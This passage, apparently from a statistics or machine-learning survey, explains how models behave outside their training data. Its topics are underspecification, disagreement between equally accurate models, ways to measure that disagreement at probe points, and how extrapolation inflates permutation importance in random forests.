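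The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so, as Hein and colleagues point out, it does not directly apply to images, where pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. It is also of little use for most probes. Shuffling features and splicing two images both keep each feature within its range, and the pregnant man is in a gap between groups of patients rather than far outside them. Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues has the same limitation, since it describes what happens as $t$ grows. In gaps, a ReLU network is still piecewise linear, but where the pieces meet depends on the training run as well as the data.

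### Drift towards a constant

For images and text, there is evidence of a more cautious pattern. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often move towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best prediction that ignores the input altogether:

$$f^*_{\text{const}} = \arg\min_{c}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(y_i, c).$$

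The constant prediction that minimizes squared error on the training data is the average training outcome. For a standard classifier, the best constant prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data, which usually means low confidence.

The experiments covered eight datasets, three loss functions and both convolutional networks and transformers. The unusual inputs included artificial ones, such as blurred photographs, and natural ones, such as sketches of objects the network had learned from photographs. To measure how unusual a set of inputs was, Kang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily the classifier could tell the two apart, the closer the network's predictions generally were to the constant.

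They also looked for the cause inside the networks. The weights of a trained layer respond strongly to only a few directions, in which the training data vary. Unfamiliar inputs have a smaller component in these directions, so the signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input, and these alone produce roughly $f^*_{\text{const}}$. The supporting theory is narrower than the experiments. It covers only very deep and wide ReLU networks for two classes, and it assumes that the internal representations of unfamiliar inputs fall outside the directions the weights respond to strongly.

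The finding is consistent with the theorem on overconfidence, which applies to inputs moved outwards without limit. Blurring a photograph or rotating a digit keeps the pixels within their range but may remove the patterns the network responds to. An image classifier can therefore give a class less probability simply because the altered image is unfamiliar, even if the alteration removed nothing relevant to that class.

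Kang and colleagues report exceptions. When they used the gradient to construct misleading images of digits, the predictions were further from the constant than those for ordinary digits. Activation maximisation and many counterfactual searches also use the gradient to select inputs with a strong response, so there is little reason to expect reversion on the inputs they select. A network that estimated age from faces reverted when the images were blurred, but speckled noise raised its estimates instead. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

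### When extrapolation works

Xu and colleagues describe one way to make extrapolation succeed, which is to build the non-linear part of the problem into the model. Their main example is finding shortest paths in a network of roads. The classical Bellman–Ford algorithm repeatedly updates the shortest known distance $d$ to each junction $u$ from its neighbours $v$:

$$d_k(u) = \min_{v}\,\big[d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u)\big],$$

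where $w(v,u)$ is the length of the road between them. A graph neural network has a similar structure. It applies a small network to each neighbour and combines the results, usually by adding them. If it takes the minimum instead, the small network only has to learn the addition inside the brackets, and ReLU networks can extrapolate that because it is linear. In the experiments, graph networks with the minimum built in did well on graphs with unseen sizes, structures and road lengths, while those that used sums did not. Within the training range the choice mattered less.

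Changing the input features can have the same effect. Xu and colleagues used a graph network to predict how bodies move under gravity, and at first gave it only each body's mass, position and velocity. They then added a feature for each pair of bodies, proportional to the acceleration that one body's gravity gives the other. This feature added no information, but it made the task nearly linear, and the network's predictions for unseen masses and distances improved. Both remedies require someone to know the right formula. Rocha and colleagues argue more generally that a model extrapolates only if its calculation has the same structure as the process that generated the data.

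Outside the training range, adding more data of the same kind helps a model much less than having the right structure. *TabularMath* (2026) tested models on tables of numbers generated by small programs, with test rows either drawn at random or taken from outside the training range. With more training rows, the share of exact answers from TabPFN v2.5, a neural network pretrained for tables, rose from 16% to 62% on the random rows but only from 3% to 8% on the rows outside the range. Its predictions outside the range still followed the true values to some extent, with a median $R^2$ of 0.76 at an intermediate number of training rows. PySR, a program that searches for explicit formulas, solved most of the problems.

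Other positive results rely on smoothness. The usual bounds add a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions to the ordinary test error, so they are of little use for large shifts. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, instead assume that the true function is holomorphic, which means that it extends to a smooth function of complex numbers. Training inputs are spread uniformly over a box from −1 to 1 in each feature, and test inputs can lie anywhere in a larger box from $-\omega$ to $\omega$. Numbers $b_i$ describe how limited the smoothness is in each feature, and $\varepsilon$ is the overall allowance. If the $b_i$ decrease fast enough and

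$$\Big[\big(\omega + \sqrt{\omega^2-1}\big)^{2/p-1} - 1\Big]\sum_i b_i < \varepsilon$$

for some $p$ between 0 and 1, then the noise-free error in the larger box falls roughly as $m^{1-1/p}$ with $m$ training examples. For $p=\tfrac12$, that is a rate of about $1/m$. The bracket is then 2.8 for a box 10% larger and 17 for one 50% larger, so the demand on smoothness rises quickly. The guarantee applies to the best fit within specially constructed families of polynomials or tanh networks, so it doesn't cover whatever network an analyst happens to have trained.

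Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, bound the error without any outcomes from the new region. Let $P$ be the training distribution, $Q$ the distribution of the new inputs, and $r$ the difference between the true function and the model. If $r$ belongs to a known class of functions $\mathcal{F}$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r^2] \le \Gamma\,\mathbb{E}_P[r^2], \qquad \Gamma = \sup_{g\in\mathcal{F},\,g\neq 0} \frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[g^2]}{\mathbb{E}_P[g^2]}.$$

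When $\mathcal{F}$ consists of weighted sums of fixed features, $\Gamma$ is the largest solution of a standard eigenvalue problem, which a computer can solve from the inputs alone.

For example, suppose the training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 and the new input is 2. If $r$ is a straight line, its squared error at 2 is at most 13 times the average squared error in the training range. If $r$ is quadratic, the factor is 164, and if it is cubic, about 2,190. How far to trust the bound therefore depends on the reason for choosing the class, and the training data cannot confirm that choice outside their range.

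Wei and colleagues applied the method to five physical systems that change abruptly at a critical point, such as a magnet at a certain temperature. They trained models on data from one side of the point and predicted the other side. Polynomials, Gaussian processes and a related kernel method recovered the structure on the far side, but the neural networks they tried did not. A neural network still had the lowest error in one system, a fluid heated from below. Physical theory gives a reason to expect simple polynomials in some of these systems. The Gaussian processes' uncertainty estimates followed the shape of the extrapolation error but underestimated its size.

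Less specific assumptions can also help. *Progression* (2024) tested forests on inputs well beyond the training range and found that ordinary ones did worst. Forests that fit a line rather than an average in each neighbourhood did much better, and two methods designed for extrapolation did better still. According to the review *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), the progression method controls the relative error up to a distance beyond the data that depends on the sample size.

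### Are models "notoriously bad" at extrapolating?

Freiesleben and König write that machine-learning models are "notoriously bad" at extrapolating to completely unseen instances, and compare this to asking an unschooled five-year-old about algebraic topology. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) describes deep learning in almost the same words. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls it a "prevailing folk-theory" that such systems interpolate well and extrapolate poorly, though it says that poor extrapolation beyond the data manifold is likely.

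The claim is too strong as a statement about all models and targets. The proofs establish the shape of a model's continuation, but whether that shape is wrong depends on the target. A ReLU network provably fails on a parabola far enough out, but it provably succeeds on a plane under the conditions of Theorem 2. A forest fails on any trend that continues past the edge of the data and is right about one that levels off there. The only proof that covers all possible targets is the negative one, which shows that data alone cannot determine the correct continuation. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this with networks that fit the same stretch of a sine wave and diverge outside it. The experimental results are also mixed, since accuracy drops only moderately in the protein experiment, from an $R^2$ of 0.60 on ordinary proteins to 0.50 on larger ones.

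The claim is more reasonable as a default. Each success above depends on the target continuing beyond the data in the same way the model does, and the analyst needs reasons from outside the training data to believe that it will. A physicist may have such reasons when modeling a magnet, but someone who shuffles the columns of a patient table usually has none.

The claim has no clear meaning for some probes. Xu and colleagues define extrapolation error as the expected loss against a true function outside the data. This definition works for molecules heavier than 400, which have true weights, but not for pregnant men, who have no true length of stay, so neither 3 days nor 6 is an error. Better extrapolation in the theorems' sense would not make either number more informative about patients, though both still show how the models behave.

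## Why equally accurate models disagree, and how to measure it

The hospital models in the previous section agree about every real patient, yet their predictions for the pregnant man range from 3 to 6 days. This is possible because regions outside the support contribute nothing to the expected loss, so functions that agree within the support can differ by any amount elsewhere. Collecting data on more patients from the same hospital doesn't help, because none of them will be pregnant men. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if even unlimited data of the available kind would not determine it. A function's correct values outside the support are non-identifiable in this sense.

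Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, make the same point with probabilities. With enough data, a classifier approximates the conditional distribution $p(y \mid x) = p(x,y)/p(x)$. Where $p(x)=0$, this formula divides zero by zero, so the classifier has nothing to approximate. Müller and colleagues trained 100 small neural networks on two inputs, 0 and 1, with the labels 0 and 1. The networks differed only in their random seed, which sets random choices such as the initial weights. All predicted well at 0 and 1, but their predictions in between differed. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs made the predictions between 0 and 1 much more alike.

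### What data from one region can reveal

Two candidate functions may also differ slightly where there are data and widely where there are none. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* proves a limit on how well any method can tell such candidates apart. The inputs come from a limited region, the training window. The outcomes follow one of two known functions, $P_1$ or $P_2$, plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gap $\varepsilon$ is the typical difference between the functions within the window:

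$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(P_1(x)-P_2(x))^2\big]}.$$

A test $T$ looks at $n$ observations from the window and names one of the two functions. According to Proposition 1,

$$\min_{k\in\{1,2\}} \Pr\nolimits_k[T = k] \;\le\; \Phi(t/2), \qquad t = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{\sigma},$$

where $\Pr_k$ is the probability when $P_k$ is the true function, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal value is below $z$. The left-hand side is the test's success rate in the worse of the two cases, so a test that always names $P_1$ scores zero. The proposition covers every method that uses only data from the window, including a comparison of held-out errors.

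The proof treats the $n$ outcomes as a point in $n$-dimensional space. Each candidate function predicts a centre, and the noise scatters the observed point around the true function's centre. The best test picks the nearer centre, so it fails only if the noise carries the point more than halfway towards the wrong one. If the centres are a distance $S$ apart, the test succeeds with probability $\Phi(S/2\sigma)$. The average of $S^2$ over random inputs is $n\varepsilon^2$, and because $\Phi(\sqrt{v}/2\sigma)$ is concave in $v$, the average success rate can't exceed $\Phi(t/2)$.

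Suppose the gap is 0.01 and the noise 0.1.

- With 100 observations, $t = 1$ and the bound is $\Phi(0.5) \approx 0.69$, not much better than tossing a coin.
- With 1,000 observations, $t \approx 3.2$ and the bound is about 0.94.
- With 10,000 observations, $t = 10$ and the bound is above 0.999999. If the gap is equally large everywhere in the window, the best test reaches this, so it is almost certain to find the right function.

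If the gap is small, the analyst can therefore fix the problem by collecting more data. If the gap is exactly zero, however, $t=0$ and the bound stays at one half for any $n$, as in the case of the pregnant man. The analyst's task is also harder in practice than in the proposition, which assumes a list of two candidates, one of which is right.

### The same fit with different continuations

One experiment in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* uses the function $\sin x$ on the window from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. The sine's degree-9 Taylor polynomial,

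$$x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \frac{x^7}{7!} + \frac{x^9}{9!},$$

stays within 0.007 of the sine in this window. At $3\pi$ the sine is back at 0, while the polynomial has reached about 796.

A network with five hidden layers, trained on noise-free values of the sine, had an error of 0.3% inside the window and 155.9% between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. These figures give the average absolute error as a percentage of the function's average absolute value, so a model that always predicts zero would have an error of 100%. An otherwise identical network that received $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs instead of $x$ had an error of 0.3% both inside and outside the window. The new inputs place every $x$ on a circle, and values beyond $\pi$ land on parts of the circle that the training data already cover. Outside the window, the same change of inputs reduced the error of TabPFN, the pretrained model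 for tables, from 226.2% to 0.1% without changing its weights.

The new inputs work because they build in the assumption that the function repeats. The second network's predictions outside the window are off by 99.8% when measured against the polynomial instead of the sine. Its error inside the window gives no evidence about whether the function repeats.

Proposition 1 does not explain why the first network failed. Without noise, anyone who had both formulas could tell the sine from the polynomial by comparing them with the data, but training makes no such comparison. It adjusts the weights to make the error small inside the window, and the network's structure determines what those weights produce outside it.

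The model class can make as much difference as the inputs. The same paper predicts the orbital periods of planets around other stars from each planet's distance to its star and the star's mass. The training data were 1,881 planets closer to their star than half the distance between the Earth and the Sun, and the test data were 481 planets farther out. With the logarithms of distance and mass as inputs, linear regression had an error of 4.2% on the close planets and a neural network had an error of 4.4%. On the distant planets, the error was 3.8% for linear regression and 60.9% for the neural network. Kepler's third law is linear in logarithms, so linear regression extrapolates correctly.

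A model with a smaller error inside the window than another can have a larger error outside it. In a test with four periodic variables, features with a frequency 10% too low gave an error of 0.004 inside the window, compared with 0.008 for the correct features. Outside the window, the features with the wrong frequency gave an error of 0.258, about 30 times as high as with the correct features.

### The Rashomon set and underspecification

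Breiman gave the existence of many equally good models a name in 2001, the Rashomon effect. It refers to Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ and a tolerance $\tau$, the Rashomon set contains every model whose loss $L$ is close to the lowest loss $L^*$ in the class:

$$\mathcal{R}_\tau = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L^* + \tau \}.$$

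In the hospital example, linear models with the added term for "male" times "pregnant" fit the data equally well whatever the term's weight. Even with $\tau = 0$, their Rashomon set therefore contains a model for every possible prediction about the pregnant man. The range of predictions is infinite, which tells the analyst little. It is more useful to ask which of these models a given training procedure would produce.

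D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with similar expected loss. This causes trouble when those models behave differently on other distributions, because the procedure doesn't distinguish the models that will behave as intended from the rest. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, define underspecification to include differing predictions outside the training distribution. They contrast this with work on the Rashomon set and on predictive multiplicity, which means conflicting predictions from equally accurate models on ordinary data. Predictive multiplicity was the subject of 35% of the papers that *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reviewed.

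D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a standard epidemic model that has two parameters, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case numbers therefore determine this difference but not the two parameters separately.

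Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day. This fits $D=5$ with $\beta=0.4$, but also $D=20$ with $\beta=0.25$. In this model, the largest share of the population infected at one time is

$$1 - \frac{1+\ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}.$$

The predicted peak is 15% of the population for the first pair and 48% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the parameters by gradient descent, and the predicted peak depended on the starting value of $D$. Some predictions differed by orders of magnitude.

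### Models that differ only in their random seed

Neural networks show the same dependence on arbitrary choices. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the same pretrained language model, BERT, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

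On held-out examples from the training distribution, every copy was between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate, and pairs of copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then used a second test set, in which the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words gives wrong answers. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such swaps of subject and object, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

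McCoy and colleagues think training can end at many different solutions when a network has few built-in assumptions to favor one over another. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) later supported this, reporting that the copies that relied on the shortcut and those that used grammar lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

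D'Amour and colleagues carried out the same kind of experiment in several fields. In one, they trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on labelled photographs from ImageNet, using different seeds. Average accuracy on ordinary test photographs was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The copies with the best ordinary scores weren't reliably the best on altered photographs. A larger network, pretrained on another image collection, had the same problem. Across 30 copies, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast.

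They also found that two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 16% of images in ImageNet and 51% in ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the seed, because the error rate also roughly tripled, from 24% to 74%, and networks that make more mistakes have more opportunities to disagree. But in a permutation test, the copies' accuracies on ObjectNet varied more than randomly distributed errors would explain.

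Correlated features can cause underspecification even in linear models. Many genetic variants are almost perfectly correlated, so geneticists group them and use one variant from each group to predict a trait. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure, each using a different choice of variants. The models performed about equally well on British test subjects, but their performance varied far more on people of other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance on the two populations was only 0.135.

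*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) shows that a better representation can remove much of the variation between seeds. Its networks learned to detect tumours in tissue images from three hospitals. Their AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one, was about 0.998 on new images from those hospitals. On images from a different hospital, the average AUC over five seeds was 0.754, with a standard deviation of 0.059. Hospitals stain tissue differently, and after the researchers converted all images to a common stain, the average rose to 0.984 and the standard deviation fell to 0.001.

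Unlike the pregnant man, all of these test inputs are realistic and have correct answers. The experiments show that the training data do not fully determine a model's behaviour, even on sentences and photographs that people find easy. They don't measure how much models disagree about shuffled rows or spliced images, so analysts have to measure that for the probes they use.

### Disagreement within the training distribution

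Equally accurate models also disagree about some ordinary inputs, and an analyst needs to know how much as a baseline. The amount depends on the measure. In the BERT experiment, two copies disagreed on about 7% of the held-out examples, but for 28% of the examples, at least one of the 100 copies was right and at least one was wrong. The share of examples with any disagreement grows as the analyst adds models, whereas the average disagreement between pairs does not.

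In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied which random choices in training make models disagree most on ordinary test data. They trained groups of 100 networks on five datasets, varying the initial weights, the order of the examples, or dropout (which randomly switches off units during training). Varying the initial weights often caused the most disagreement, even though it often left fewer networks close to the best accuracy. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much they disagree.

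Disagreement on ordinary inputs can also be mild. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used records of more than 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons to predict who would return to prison. They found many similarly accurate models with different coefficients, but these models agreed about individuals much more often than in the theoretical worst case. They may have agreed partly because they were all simple scoring rules with the same restrictions on which features could raise the predicted risk.

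Some properties vary widely between models even close to the data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how often a computer can prove that no small change to an input would alter a network's prediction. Across ten seeds, the standard deviation of this measure was 28.8%, and the gap between the best and worst networks was 83%. Earlier work with 50 seeds found a standard deviation of 0.1% for ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

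### Measuring disagreement at the probe points

An analyst can find out how far the answers to a set of probes depend on arbitrary choices by refitting the model:

1. Train many models with new random seeds, on resampled training data, and from other model classes.
2. Keep those whose error on held-out data is within a small tolerance of the best.
3. Obtain each remaining model's prediction for every probe and for a sample of held-out real examples.
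4. Calculate the spread of the predictions at each point, and compare the probes with the real examples.

For numerical predictions, the spread at a point $x$ can be the standard deviation across the $M$ models,

$$s(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2},$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is their average prediction. For classifiers, it can be the share of model pairs that give different labels.

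Changing the random seed is the easiest way to produce different models, but it has no effect on a method without randomness, such as ordinary linear regression. Resampling usually means the bootstrap, which draws as many examples as the original data contain, allowing repeats. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) lists further options, including deliberately changing a trained network's weights. For some simple model classes, such as small decision trees, a computer can list the entire Rashomon set.

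The second step matters because a model can disagree with the others just by being less accurate. However, the tolerance shouldn't be so strict that it selects models by luck. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and split the test images into two halves. The networks that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. Most of the difference in test scores between seeds was therefore noise from the finite test set. But when the test distribution differed from the training distribution, Jordan found that some networks really were better than others.

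The number of refits determines what the analyst can detect. If one training run in ten produces a model that behaves differently at the probe, ten refits have a 35% chance of missing this behavior and thirty have a 4% chance. When Apicella and colleagues estimated the share of networks that falls within the tolerance, the typical standard deviation of the estimate was about 0.10 with ten networks, 0.05 with fifty and 0.03 with a hundred.

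In the hospital example, five models from the previous section agree about all real patients: the linear model, the two decision trees, the forest and the Gaussian process with the short length scale. For the pregnant man, they predict 4, 6, 3, 4.5 and 5.2 days, a standard deviation of about 1.1 days. Shuffling pregnancy status creates about 20 pregnant men among 1,000 rows, so the average spread over all rows is only 0.02 days. An analyst who looked only at that average would conclude that the models agree.

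It is therefore better to map how the spread varies, for example by plotting it against distance from the data or along a partial dependence plot. The map can show that part of a curve is stable and part is arbitrary, or that the spread is no larger at the probes than at real examples.

### Why agreement does not prove that an answer is right

A large spread shows that the data and the accuracy requirement don't determine the answer. A small spread is harder to interpret, because the models may agree for a reason unrelated to the data. For example, models with the same inductive bias (the assumptions a learning method adds to the data) can all fill a gap in the data the same way.

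Suppose the analyst refits only the linear model for the hospital, using bootstrap samples. Its prediction for the pregnant man is the average stay of men, plus that of pregnant women, minus that of other women. If individual stays within each group have a standard deviation of 2 days, the refitted predictions for the pregnant man have a standard deviation of

$$2\sqrt{\frac{1}{500}+\frac{1}{40}+\frac{1}{460}} \approx 0.34 \text{ days}.$$

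For real pregnant women, it is $2/\sqrt{40} \approx 0.32$ days. The two are almost the same, so this check would suggest that the model's predictions are nearly as reliable for pregnant men as for pregnant women. All the refits are built on the assumption that pregnancy shortens a man's stay by as much as a woman's. Resampling doesn't test this assumption, but adding a single decision tree to the comparison would expose it.

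Neural networks can share errors too. The network that failed on the sine had an average error of 155.9% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of only 4 points, so all three runs failed about equally badly. Networks can also share errors on ordinary data. In the BERT experiment, all 100 copies mislabeled the same 526 of the 9,815 held-out examples, although McCoy and colleagues note that some of the official labels are arguably mistaken.

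Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, warn that systems which send a case to a human expert only when models disagree will miss errors that the models share. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, encountered the same problem when they tried to correct models by comparing them in pairs. Comparing two models can't reveal a bias that both have, so they also compared each model's predictions with the true outcomes of similar validation examples, which don't exist for probes outside the data.

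Models can also agree because they share a useful assumption. Müller and colleagues point out that a network whose structure makes it ignore an object's position will behave predictably when the object moves to a position not seen in training. Whether the models' shared answer is right depends on whether position is irrelevant to the task.

One way to make the check more demanding is to search for models that disagree. Teney and colleagues observe that different initial weights don't always produce substantially different networks. They train several networks together and penalise each pair for responding to the same changes in an input. The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between the two networks' gradients,

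$$\cos^2\!\big(\nabla_x f_1(x),\, \nabla_x f_2(x)\big),$$

which is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In a task that involved answering questions about photographs, this produced three networks that gave the same answers to most of the held-out questions but relied on different parts of the image.

Teney and colleagues add a second penalty that discourages the networks from responding to changes that lead off the data manifold. Without it, two networks could satisfy the first penalty by differing only on unnatural images while responding the same way to natural ones. Such differences don't help Teney and colleagues, who want better predictions on realistic images. But an analyst who wants to check probes outside the data would have a reason to leave out the second penalty, because those differences affect the probes.

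Outcomes from just beyond the training data provide stronger evidence than any comparison between models. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* recommends holding out a strip of data at the edge and choosing the model that predicts it best. Suppose two candidate functions differ by $\varepsilon$ within the training window and move apart at a rate of at least $r$ beyond it. A strip of width $\sqrt{3}\,\varepsilon/r$ is then wide enough for the typical gap between them there to be at least $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$, the width is about 0.17.

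In 300 trials with the sine function, this method always picked the sine and cosine inputs over polynomials and the raw input. Cross-validation, which holds out parts of the training window instead, picked them in 81.3% of the trials. The method needs real outcomes from outside the training region, which an astronomer can get by observing planets farther from their stars. The hospital can't observe how long pregnant men stay, so it can measure how much models disagree about them but can't tell which model is right.

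## How extrapolation distorts importance scores and effect plots

A researcher who simulates data chooses the function behind the outcomes and so, unlike the hospital, knows the correct prediction for every shuffled row. In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) used such simulations to check permutation importance and partial dependence plots. The paper expands *Please Stop Permuting Features* and appeared in a statistics journal in 2021.

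### Ten features with known effects

In the main simulation, the outcome is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise $\epsilon$, which has a standard deviation of 0.1:

$$y = x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\,x_6+0.5\,x_7+0.8\,x_8+1.2\,x_9+1.5\,x_{10}+\epsilon.$$

Each feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. All are independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are correlated normal variables converted to the 0–1 scale. $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ have the same weight as $x_1$ and $x_2$, so they serve as a comparison.

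Shuffling replaces a feature's value with an independent one, and the squared difference between two independent values from this range averages 1/6. With squared error as the loss, the correct permutation importance for a feature with weight $\beta$ in the true function is therefore $\beta^2/6$.

| Feature | Weight | Correct score |
|---|---|---|
| $x_{10}$ | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| $x_9$ | 1.2 | 0.240 |
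| $x_1$ to $x_5$ | 1 | 0.167 |
| $x_8$ | 0.8 | 0.107 |
| $x_7$ | 0.5 | 0.042 |
| $x_6$ | 0 | 0 |

This calculation does not depend on the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so a reliable procedure would rank both features equal to $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and below $x_9$ and $x_{10}$, whatever the correlation.

Hooker and Mentch's first version of the paper compared linear models, random forests and neural networks on ten simulated data sets of 200 examples, once with independent features and once with two features correlated at 0.9. The importance scores ranked the features correctly for the linear models in both cases, but overrated the correlated pair for the forests and networks. Hooker and colleagues report that this bias grows with the correlation. It can place both features above others with larger weights.

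Such an error matters if an analyst uses the scores to choose features, for example by repeatedly dropping the lowest-scoring one. Dropping $x_2$ but keeping $x_1$ raises the squared error by only about 0.017, because $x_1$ carries most of the same information, while dropping $x_9$ raises it by 0.12. An analyst who trusts the inflated scores could keep both $x_1$ and $x_2$ and discard $x_9$.

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the test with 2,000 examples per data set and 50 repetitions. With independent features, the scores from all three types of model matched the correct ones. At a correlation of 0.9, the forest again inflated the scores of the correlated pair, but the neural network's and linear model's scores stayed close to those for independent features. On new data, the network had an $R^2$ of about 0.99, compared with 0.85 for the forest. The software also differed from that used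 in the original test, so the larger sample may not be the only reason the network did better.

### Why the linear model gets it right

Theorem 1 of Hooker and colleagues explains the linear model's scores. Suppose an analyst fits a linear model by least squares and calculates permutation importance on the training data with squared error. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the score of feature $j$ is

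$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathrm{PI}_j] = \frac{2\hat\beta_j^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_{ij}-\bar x_j)^2,$$

where $\hat\beta_j$ is the fitted weight and $\bar x_j$ the feature's mean. The score is twice the squared weight times the feature's variance. For a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance is 1/12, which gives the $\beta^2/6$ in the table.

The proof takes a few lines. Let $r_i$ be the model's error on example $i$ before the shuffle, and let $\Delta_i = \hat\beta_j(x_{ij}-x_{ij}^{\pi})$ be the change in its prediction, where $x_{ij}^{\pi}$ is the shuffled value. The squared error changes by

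$$(r_i+\Delta_i)^2 - r_i^2 = \Delta_i^2 + 2r_i\Delta_i.$$

Least squares makes the errors $r_i$ sum to zero and leaves them uncorrelated with every feature, so the second term is zero after summing over the examples and averaging over shuffles. The average of $\Delta_i^2$ then gives the formula.

No other feature appears in the formula, so for a given fitted weight, dependence between features can't change the score. The shuffled rows still lie far from the data, but dependence alone does no harm here because both the model and the true function in the simulation are planes. Forests and networks also give correct scores when the features are independent, so the distortion requires both dependent features and a flexible model.

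The theorem concerns scores on the training data. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion show in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* that on new data, a useless feature can keep a non-zero score even in a linear model, however many test examples there are. Because the training set is finite, the model gives the useless feature a small weight by chance, and errors in the weights of correlated features offset it. Shuffling the useless feature removes this offset. The effect is usually small. For two features with variance 1, a correlation of 0.9, a noise variance of 1 and 100 training examples, the useless feature scores about 0.09 on average, while a feature with weight 1 scores about 2. The useless feature's score shrinks towards zero with more training data.

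The protection also disappears when the linear model includes products of features. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted such a model to 506 records of Boston house prices, and it had an $R^2$ of about 0.92 on test data. Shuffling one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the squared error by about 220. Predicting the average price for every house would give a squared error of about 84. When they restricted the shuffle to more realistic combinations, the increase fell to 0.72. As with the product of "male" and "pregnant" in the hospital example, the real records do little to determine some of the weights that affect predictions for the shuffled records. A random forest trained on the same houses was much less affected, so forests aren't always the most affected models.

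### How a forest credits an irrelevant feature

To find the mechanism, Hooker and colleagues reduced the problem to two correlated features and an outcome that depends only on the first, $y = x_1 + \epsilon$. They trained 100 random forests and mapped the average prediction over the square of possible inputs. Where there were data, the predictions followed $x_1$. In the two empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, the predictions also changed with $x_2$.

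At a correlation of 0.9, shuffling one feature across 2,000 rows puts about 125 of them in the corner where $x_1$ is in its top quarter and $x_2$ is in its bottom quarter. The expected number of real rows there is 0.13. Collecting more data fills such corners very slowly, since an analyst would need about 15,000 rows to expect a single one in this corner.

A tree still returns an average of training outcomes for a point in an empty corner, where one feature is high and the other is low. Each leaf is a rectangle that must contain some training data, so the leaf covering the corner extends along one axis to examples where both features are high, or along the other to examples where both are low.

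Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of the examples lie near (0.1, 0.1) and half near (0.9, 0.9), and the outcome equals $x_1$. A split on either feature separates the two clusters equally well. At the shuffled point (0.9, 0.1), where the correct answer is 0.9, a tree that splits on $x_1$ returns 0.9 and one that splits on $x_2$ returns 0.1. If a quarter of the trees split on $x_2$, the forest returns 0.7. The importance of $x_1$ is then 0.18 and that of $x_2$ is 0.02, whereas the true function gives 0.32 and zero.

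So the irrelevant feature gains importance and the relevant one loses some. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) focuses on the loss, which it calls masking. When several features carry nearly the same information, the forest spreads its splits among them, so shuffling any one of them reduces accuracy only slightly.

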